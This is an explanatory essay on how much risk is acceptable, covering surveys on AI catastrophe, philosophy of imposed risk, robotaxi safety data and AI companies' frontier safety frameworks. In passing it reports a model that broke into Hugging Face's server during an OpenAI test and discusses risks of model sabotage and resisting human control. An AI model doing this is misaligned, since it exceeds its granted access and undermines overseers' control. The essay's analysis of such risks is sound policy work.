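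Zeckhauser and Viscusi warn that people who don't share the cost of reducing a risk tend to ask for too much safety. An Australian survey of 933 people partly avoided this problem by including trade-offs in its questions (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Of respondents, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

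These answers are much more cautious than Bostrom's simplest model, under which a risk of about 33% would be acceptable for the same 20 extra years. The ten-year delay would also be unacceptable under that model if AI could cure ageing, because someone with 40 years left has about a 22% chance of dying during the delay. The respondents may be more cautious because they care about future generations, dread a catastrophe more than they value extra years, or doubt that the benefits will arrive.

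In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel says that, according to expert assessments, AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than that, equivalent to five large airliners crashing every day. His comparison turns a chance of one enormous disaster (Factory B) into a steady daily toll (Factory A). A firmer comparison is with the 1% risk that half of respondents refused. The expert forecasters Noetel cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%.

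Even people who expect AI to cause human extinction don't necessarily make it a political priority. Among 3,008 registered American voters polled in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, interprets this as a lack of concern. Some of these voters may be unconcerned, but others may think that voting cannot change what AI companies do, or may have more immediate worries, such as paying the rent.

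### Why a right never to face risk is too strict

Even if 80% of people would accept a risk, it doesn't follow that they may impose it on the other 20%. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. One person can be in all three groups, as when someone chooses to climb a mountain. With a robotaxi, the company decides and profits, the passenger benefits from the ride but is also exposed to the risk, and a pedestrian may be exposed without benefiting.

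The pedestrian depends on a decision she has no say in. Douglas and colleagues call this a danger of domination, which in political philosophy means being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A company might keep the risk to pedestrians very low and still dominate them, if only its own goodwill stops it from raising the risk later. They also point out that exposing people to danger can wrong them even if no harm results, as when a reckless driver happens to hit nobody.

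An absolute right never to be exposed to risk by others would protect the pedestrian, but it would also let any one person block everyday activities. The philosopher Robert Nozick recognised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A bus driver exposes everyone along the route to a small chance of death, and a person who cooks dinner exposes the neighbours to a small chance of fire.

A right not to be exposed to risks above some threshold, such as one in a million, would not protect people enough. A thousand companies could each impose a risk just below the threshold and together expose each person to a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The reason for imposing a risk also matters. Someone who, for fun, fires a gun with two million chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger wrongs him, even though the risk is below the threshold.

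Hansson, who compiled the list of fallacies about risk, proposed another answer in a 2003 article. He keeps the right but lets people expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. I may drive near you because you may drive near me, and we both gain from having roads. People can also gain in different ways, so a neighbour who has no car may benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The sleeping stranger gets nothing from the gun, so firing it remains wrong however small the risk. Running the polluting factory is also wrong unless its neighbours get a fair share of what it earns.

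This answer fits ordinary life well, but the result depends on how broadly someone defines the practice. If the practice is technological progress as a whole, almost everyone alive has gained from it, and nearly any new risk could be acceptable. If it is the training of one particular AI model, most of the people exposed may gain very little. The result also depends on the alternative used for comparison, since someone might be better off with fast AI development than with none, but better off still with slower development. Hansson's principle therefore doesn't automatically favor either side, though it does require AI companies to show how the people they expose would benefit.

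### What each person could reasonably reject

Other philosophers, called contractualists, follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. They compare individuals' complaints one by one, so small gains to many people cannot together outweigh a very large loss to one. This protects the factory's neighbours better than comparing totals would.

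But contractualism seems to forbid too much. Air travel gives millions of people a modest benefit and occasionally kills someone on the ground. If contractualists compare complaints after a crash, the dead person's complaint is far stronger than that of any traveller who would otherwise have had to take the train, so flying would be wrong.

To avoid this result, some contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Johann Frick defends this approach in a 2015 article, "Contractualism and Social Risk", with an example in which a million children will die of a disease unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a damaged leg. With the other, each child would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying and would otherwise be unharmed. Many parents would choose the second for their own child, although about 1,000 children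 would then die. This approach permits the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects.

But suppose a blood test could show which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail. Once doctors had the results, those children would have an overwhelming complaint, and it would become wrong to use the second vaccine. The same number of children would die whether or not anyone ran the test. Critics find it strange that the right decision should depend on whether the test has been run. Defenders reply that taking a chance on a child's behalf is very different from sacrificing a child whose death is certain.

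With AI, people's prospects may already differ. Suppose, as in the more modest version of Bostrom's model, that superintelligence would add 20 years to each life, and that launching it carries a 40% risk of killing everyone:

- A person with 10 years left would expect 0.6 × 30 = 18 years.
- A child with 70 years left would expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 years.

The child loses sixteen years and the older person gains eight, but the older person has much less time left, so contractualists could disagree about whose complaint is stronger. They would probably agree that an average over the whole population doesn't settle the question.

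### Consent and compensation

Consent makes many of these problems easier. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who understands the danger and is free to refuse, but not on one who has declined. Most defenders of consent therefore ask that people be informed and have a real alternative, as well as sign a form.

Compensation can partly make up for a lack of consent. The market sometimes gives workers extra pay for dangerous jobs, but not reliably. Otway and Cohen cite wage-setting guides in which danger accounts for at most 10% of pay. They also found that American coal miners generally earned more in large mines, although small mines had more accidents.

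Compensating people after they are harmed can work better. Since the late 1980s, the United States has run a fund for people injured by certain vaccines, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Families don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Vaccination protects other people as well as the patient, so it seems fair for everyone who is vaccinated to help pay for the few who are hurt. This arrangement is close to Hansson's idea of a fair practice. But money cannot compensate the dead, and a fund can pay out only if enough of society survives the harm.

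### Does using AI amount to consent?

Defenders of AI companies can point out that nobody has to buy the companies' products. If people keep using chatbots despite the warnings, they seem to have decided that the benefits are worth the risks. This argument uses Starr's method again, and it has some force because people probably know better than a regulator whether a chatbot helps them.

Users, though, have at most accepted risks to themselves. Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots. The other half can still lose money to swindlers who use AI to imitate a relative's voice. Hugging Face had not agreed to be hacked during OpenAI's test. Non-users also bear ordinary costs, such as higher electricity bills. In one poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, more than named job losses.

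Many users have little choice about using AI. An employee may have to use it because her employer requires it, or a student because everyone else in the class does. Very few people can judge the risk of a company's next model when they sign up for the current one, since the next one doesn't exist yet.

Non-users can also benefit from other people's use of AI, for example if their doctor uses it to find a tumour earlier. These benefits affect whether the risk is fair, but receiving them does not amount to consenting to it, just as someone whose rent is paid by a stranger has not agreed to let the stranger store explosives in their cellar.

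### No technology has had unanimous consent

The strongest reply to a demand for everyone's consent is that society has never required it before adopting a new technology. The first cars, for example, appeared without a vote of all pedestrians. If everyone had a veto, one person could block a vaccine or a power station, even though the people who would have benefited never agreed to go without it. Requiring unanimous consent for change but not for the status quo would favor existing risks, perhaps without good reason.

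This is a good argument against requiring unanimity, but it doesn't follow that companies may decide alone. Parliament had to pass an Act before a nineteenth-century British railway company could take anyone's land. Landowners could object to a parliamentary committee, and the company had to pay them for what it took. From 1930, British drivers had to have insurance that covered injuries to other people, after decades in which victims often received no compensation. In both cases, a public body set conditions that the objectors could influence, and people who lost out had a claim to compensation.

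Elected governments can make such decisions for people who disagree, although a majority can treat a minority unfairly, so Hansson's question about who benefits would still apply. The surveys suggest that American voters would want stricter conditions for AI than exist now. But a national government acts only for its own people, and the risks of AI cross borders. The Australians who refused a 1% chance of catastrophe have no vote in the United States, where several of the largest AI companies are based.

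## How safe must a self-driving car be?

Robotaxis also expose people to a risk they never agreed to, but researchers can at least measure it. They can probably judge the danger of automated driving better than that of any other use of AI, because they can compare it with human driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried the public in cars without drivers since 2020 and publishes how far those cars travel and how often they crash. Deciding whether that record is good enough still requires a standard.

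### Safer than which driver?

The simplest standard is that an automated car should be safer than the average human driver. Engineers call this a positive risk balance, and it resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the old one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes positive risk balance as a common approach, usually stated as a lower death rate.

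The average is a low bar because it includes drunk drivers. In the United States, alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, everyone else has fatal crashes at roughly 59% of the average rate. A car that was 10% safer than average would then be about one and a half times as dangerous as a sober driver:

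0.90 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.5

Sober people who switched to such a car would increase their own risk, even if the roads became safer overall.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard. Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and must make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. In a 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, the government proposed to judge this by behaviour, such as spotting hazards early and obeying traffic rules. Some respondents to earlier questions thought the standard was too low for a machine, but companies replied that nobody had defined a higher one.

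Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash. Police record crashes, but no agency records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Examiners can test a car's behaviour before its release, but a car that drives well in a test may still have rare and deadly faults.

A third standard is that the car should pose no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts" (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). This definition leaves someone else to make the value judgement that Lowrance described. But the unreasonable-risk test lets a regulator act against a particular dangerous behaviour in a car that is safer than human drivers overall. Waymo also uses this test, and argues in a safety case that each new version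 of its software meets it.

### 275 million miles without a death

Whatever the standard, somebody has to show that a car meets it. In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same answer:

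3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour without a fatal crash, would need about 12.5 years to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer.

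Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' death rate by test driving before release. They recommended pilot schemes, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

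By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. But that calculation assumes that nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo and other cars stopped in traffic. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately.

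### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

If testing can't settle the question, regulators have to decide how much evidence of safety to demand before they let people buy the cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled 500 possible futures. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and over the short term in most.

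RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Very little of this difference comes from the first cars. If cars that were 10% safer took over 1% of American driving, they would prevent about 37 of the roughly 37,000 deaths a year. The result depends on what happens afterwards:

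- **Learning:** the cars improve by driving on public roads, so wide use makes them safer sooner. In the example, the cars released early are about 90% safer than people by 2035, five years before the stricter policy allows any on sale.
- **Adoption:** people keep switching to the cars until these cover 80% of all miles, which takes 40 years after an early release and 30 after a late one.
- **Public reaction:** no early crash turns buyers or legislators against the technology.

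Kalra did not rely on the last assumption. She warned that a backlash over one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and she thought the right policy was probably between the two extremes. Her husband was then president of Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, though RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

Waymo's history raises doubts about the assumption about how self-driving cars learn. Its total driverless mileage is less than one ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year, yet its cars already have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A small fleet, helped by simulation and supervised testing, seems to have achieved much of the improvement that the model predicted from mass adoption. The slow rollout still had a downside, because human drivers went on killing people in the meantime.

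In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays another objection, that a drug company cannot avoid clinical trial rules by arguing that its patients would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is fair, and patients in a trial have at least agreed to take part.

### How safe people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added 549 in South Korea. Half of the respondents rated a series of risks for traffic with human drivers, and the other half rated them for self-driving cars. They rated each risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The surveys did not ask how much safer self-driving cars should be.

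The researchers estimated the death rates that a given share of people would accept from self-driving cars and from human-driven cars. On average, respondents in China accepted a rate 4.7 times lower from self-driving cars than from human-driven ones, and respondents in South Korea accepted a rate 5.5 times lower. The researchers summarise this as a demand that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe.

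Respondents considered even the existing danger from human drivers too high, which makes this demand stricter than it sounds. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 from human drivers and about 1 in 450,000 from self-driving cars. The country's actual rate was about 1 in 12,000. Taken literally, these answers mean that self-driving cars would have to be 38 times as safe as the country's existing traffic. But people who called that traffic unacceptable still used the roads, so they might also accept less safety from a self-driving car that they found useful.

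In another experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined riding with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each with an average safety record. They accepted less risk from the car, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear or dread did. If that is generally true, a long and public safety record may make people much more willing to accept self-driving cars.

### What the crash records show

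Waymo compares its cars with ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, using crashes reported to the police. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injuries, it also allows for the estimated 32% of crashes that human drivers never report. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. These are the rates per million miles for the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of crashes on the assumption that the human rate is exact:

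- **Serious injury or death:** 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers, a reduction of 95% (interval 85% to 99%).
- **Any injury:** 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82% (79% to 85%).
- **An airbag going off in any vehicle:** 0.29 and 1.61, a reduction of 82% (77% to 85%).

The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. An 82% reduction in injury crashes makes Waymo more than five times as safe as local drivers. That would satisfy Liu's respondents if they were comparing it with real traffic.

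Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. Their study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The interval, calculated as above, is about 59% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

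No such figures exist for Waymo's rivals, because they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the US government, but it can compare only the kinds of crashes they have, not how often they crash.

Waymo's cars are newer than most people's, but this explains little of its safety advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Its injury numbers could also be lower because robotaxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries.

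The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other hired cars, and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a much higher rate of serious ones. The transport writer Andrew Miller rejects that finding. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that the cars crash less than people do, but argues that human driving is far too dangerous to serve as a standard, a view Sweden's Vision Zero engineers would probably share.

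### What a better average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue that a car can be safer than the average human driver and still not be acceptably safe. For example, automated cars could cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60 while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30. So far, however, Waymo's figures show 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. City-wide totals could still hide a problem in one neighbourhood. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district, though it also has an unusually large number of emergencies.

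Automated cars can also cause harm in ways that human drivers rarely do. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month. Other robotaxis have blocked fire engines and ambulances, and crash statistics would not include a death caused by such a delay.

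Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children off. The company recalled its software in December 2025, but in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

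Koopman considers Waymo's safety claims overstated and expects it will be years before anyone knows the overall effect of robotaxis at scale. Until then, he thinks, the public will judge them one incident at a time. The IIHS results make the averages hard to dismiss, and the averages are the better guide to whether the cars should be on the road, though individual incidents better show what the company must fix. NHTSA can require Waymo's cars to stop for school buses even if it accepts that they crash less often than human drivers.

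### What general-purpose AI lacks

Regulators can judge automated cars this way because driving has several helpful features, and general-purpose AI has few of them:

- **Frequent, small harms:** each crash hurts a few people at most, and crashes are common enough to count. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so at its present rate it has about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. A software update that doubled the danger would cause about 21, and the company would probably notice within a month or two. Chatbots also do frequent, small harm, such as giving bad advice, but the catastrophes that worry Irving and Bengio would resemble an accident at Factory B.
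- **A human baseline:** police forces have recorded crashes for decades, and governments estimate how far people drive. No similar record shows how often people would do harm if they did everything that users ask of a chatbot.
- **Gradual release:** Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. A company can give a new chatbot to hundreds of millions of people in a day.
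- **Recalls:** Waymo can correct its software or take its cars off the road. An AI company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

Even in driving, failures are not fully independent, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. When a concert overloaded a mobile phone network in San Francisco, a group of robotaxis lost their connection and stopped in the road together. An earthquake could strand many more when fire engines need to get through.

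AI systems with one well-defined job can share most of these advantages. A hospital can compare a program that reads X-rays with its own radiologists, introduce it one department at a time and switch it off if it misses too many tumours. Doing the same would be much harder for a general-purpose model that writes software for one user, gives medical advice to another and controls a third user's computer.

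## How do AI companies decide that a new model is safe enough?

Before its release, a new general-purpose model has no safety record comparable to Waymo's crash data. The harms that most worry developers have never happened, and developers cannot wait for one to happen before they judge the risk. They therefore test what a model can do, then judge whether their safeguards are strong enough for a model with those abilities. The leading companies have published frameworks that set out which abilities they look for and how they will respond. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

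### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as HSE's limit for the public of a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. That threshold doesn't depend on how likely such an attack is.

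In a 2024 paper, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds have a better foundation than capability thresholds, because people care about harm, and an ability leads to harm only if somebody wants to misuse it, can get the equipment and gets past the safeguards. But they say it is easier to test an ability than to estimate the chance of an attack that has no precedent. They recommend that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model.

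Suppose a company decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. It estimates that 100 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. When the chances are small, the added risk is roughly the number of groups multiplied by how much the model raises each group's chance of success:

100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000

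The model may therefore raise each group's chance by at most one in a million. Biologists then judge which abilities would raise it by more than that, such as spotting the mistake that usually defeats beginners in a laboratory procedure, and the company uses these abilities as its capability threshold. A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99 out of 100 groups, the model could raise the remaining group's chance by as much as 1 in 10,000 without exceeding the company's limit. Aviation regulators reached their limit of one in a billion in a similar way.

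Every figure in the example is open to dispute. With 1,000 groups instead of 100, for instance, the permitted rise would be a tenth as large. But critics can see the figures and argue for better ones. If a company skips the first step, nobody can tell how much risk its capability thresholds allow.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to play a larger part in safety decisions as risk estimates improve. They also think regulators have the best claim to set the thresholds, because a company that sets its own decides how much danger other people face.

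### Three frameworks compared

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (described here in its third version, from September 2025). All three rely on capability thresholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abilities covered** | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model itself; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; resisting human control |
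| **What crossing a threshold triggers** | For weapons, set safeguards; otherwise mostly published risk analysis and safety goals | Safeguards before release, and at the higher level during development too | A safety case before release, and stronger security |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |
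| **Training and internal use** | Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Covered at the higher level | Large-scale internal use, for models that could automate AI research |

People inside each company make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's advisory group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and its "Critical" level if it could create new ones.

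OpenAI requires the safeguards for a High model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't say how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, which leaves just as much to the decision-makers' judgement.

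Frameworks that cover only release would miss some of the danger. The model that broke into Hugging Face's server did so during one of OpenAI's own tests. A model that a company uses to write its code and train its next models could also do damage long before any customer sees it. In September 2026 OpenAI went further than its framework by proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

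In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older, safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, and most had not said which capabilities would make them stop development.

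The study graded documents, so a low score doesn't prove that a company behaves recklessly. A dangerous machine can also have an impressive safety case, as Nimrod's did. But a missing risk tolerance matters in practice, because it lets managers choose a limit after they have seen the estimate. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study appeared, but the policy still gives no numerical limit on risk.

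### How Anthropic's promise changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic came closer than that to promising a limit on risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. This put the burden of proof on the company, whereas the Supreme Court's benzene decision put it on the regulator.

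Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. But a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The first version of the policy had made the exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

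Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the language that had implied a pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear tests:** its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but by the time they finish, more powerful models are available.
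- **Politics:** governments have given priority to competitiveness and growth, and a company's announcement that it has crossed a threshold has not moved them to act.
- **Cost of acting alone:** RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, "currently not possible".

According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

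Anthropic now separates its own commitments, which it will keep regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to keep its existing safeguards against weapons-making, but protection against theft by governments has become an industry recommendation. It will still delay a model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close behind. The second is when all the rivals with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

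Both situations may be rare. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is probably helping to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition again in July. A model would not cross the threshold if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed steady.

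There may be good reasons for that change, but frequent revisions weaken any threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects companies to redefine a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses none. He approves of some flexibility but wants companies to have a much stronger justification for loosening a rule while a decision depends on it.

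### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old promise. For each type of catastrophe, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.0 introduced these duties and version 3.4 keeps them.

The first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February alongside the new policy. Anthropic rated the risks of sabotage by its models and of ordinary chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", although the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by the evaluation group METR found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

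Anthropic described three kinds of benefit that it could provide only as a leading AI company:

- **Useful applications:** it gives non-profit organisations discounts of 70–75% and puts extra effort into science, health and education.
- **Practical safety methods:** it develops safeguards, makes them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, and publishes many of them for others to copy.
- **Information:** it reports on what its models can do, and advises governments with a credibility that it thinks comes from building such models.

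In its two-sentence determination, Anthropic says it believes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and the work keeps the company in a position to do these things. It adds that if risks rise, the argument may have to rely more on the section on benefits.

This reasoning is careful in that Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds to what the industry would provide anyway. If a company compared its marginal risk with the benefits of AI as a whole, including every disease that AI might cure, the comparison would be unfairly favorable to the company. February's report also defines absolute risk in a demanding way, as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

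But no outsider could check the calculation, because Anthropic's ratings are words rather than figures that an inspector can change, like those used to argue for or against the £3 million barrier. If "low" means a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a billion people, the expected harm is 100,000 deaths, but if it means 1 in 100, the expected harm is ten million. The report also compares remaining a leading AI company with giving up that position, although Anthropic has other options, such as releasing models more slowly.

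Some of the benefits also depend on there being a danger to guard against. Research into safeguards for very capable models is valuable largely because companies, including Anthropic, are building such models. The research can still be worthwhile if it protects people from every developer's models, but that benefit has to exceed whatever danger Anthropic adds by speeding up the race. The report describes this effect as hard to analyse and includes it as a caveat to its low ratings.

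In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still concluded that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test. The benefits it listed now included its cautious handling of a powerful model called Claude Mythos Preview, its refusal to support certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its support for some safety laws.

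Thezvi finds some merit in these claims but says that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this". Anthropic drafted the analysis, and its executives approved it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

For biological weapons, the August report does give probabilities. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group or government attempts to design an unprecedented weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% a decade. It puts the overall risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 a decade, which is what those ranges give for about ten such groups:

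10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1/20,000

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1/50

The estimate seems to cover the whole threat, not only what Anthropic's models add to it. Thezvi thinks even the upper figure is too low, but still high enough to make the problem extremely important. Publishing the estimate lets him say which step he disputes. It would be more useful with a risk threshold beside it, since readers can't tell what figure would have made Anthropic stop.

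The reports also disclose mistakes. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological-weapons filters, a failure The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, now praises them for revealing so much that Anthropic could have kept secret. This candour is valuable whether or not one accepts the cost-benefit conclusion, because BAE Systems was far less open about Nimrod.

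### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic justified dropping the pause mainly with an argument from marginal risk. The argument's best-known defender is Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. In its strongest form, the argument is that a careful company that stops alone may make everyone less safe.

Suppose three companies share the market equally. The careful one adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the other two add 0.5 points each, for a total of 1.2%. The careful company then stops, and its customers divide themselves between the others. If the risk grows in proportion to use, each of the remaining companies now adds 0.75 points:

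0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5%

The pause has raised the risk by a quarter. It may also have other drawbacks, since the careful company can no longer study the most capable models or show that strong safeguards are affordable, and lawmakers may listen to it less. Anthropic can point to some influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first. On this view, a promise to pause made sense as a step towards rules for everyone. Karnofsky now thinks that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", so a company that kept the promise would probably give up its influence for very little.

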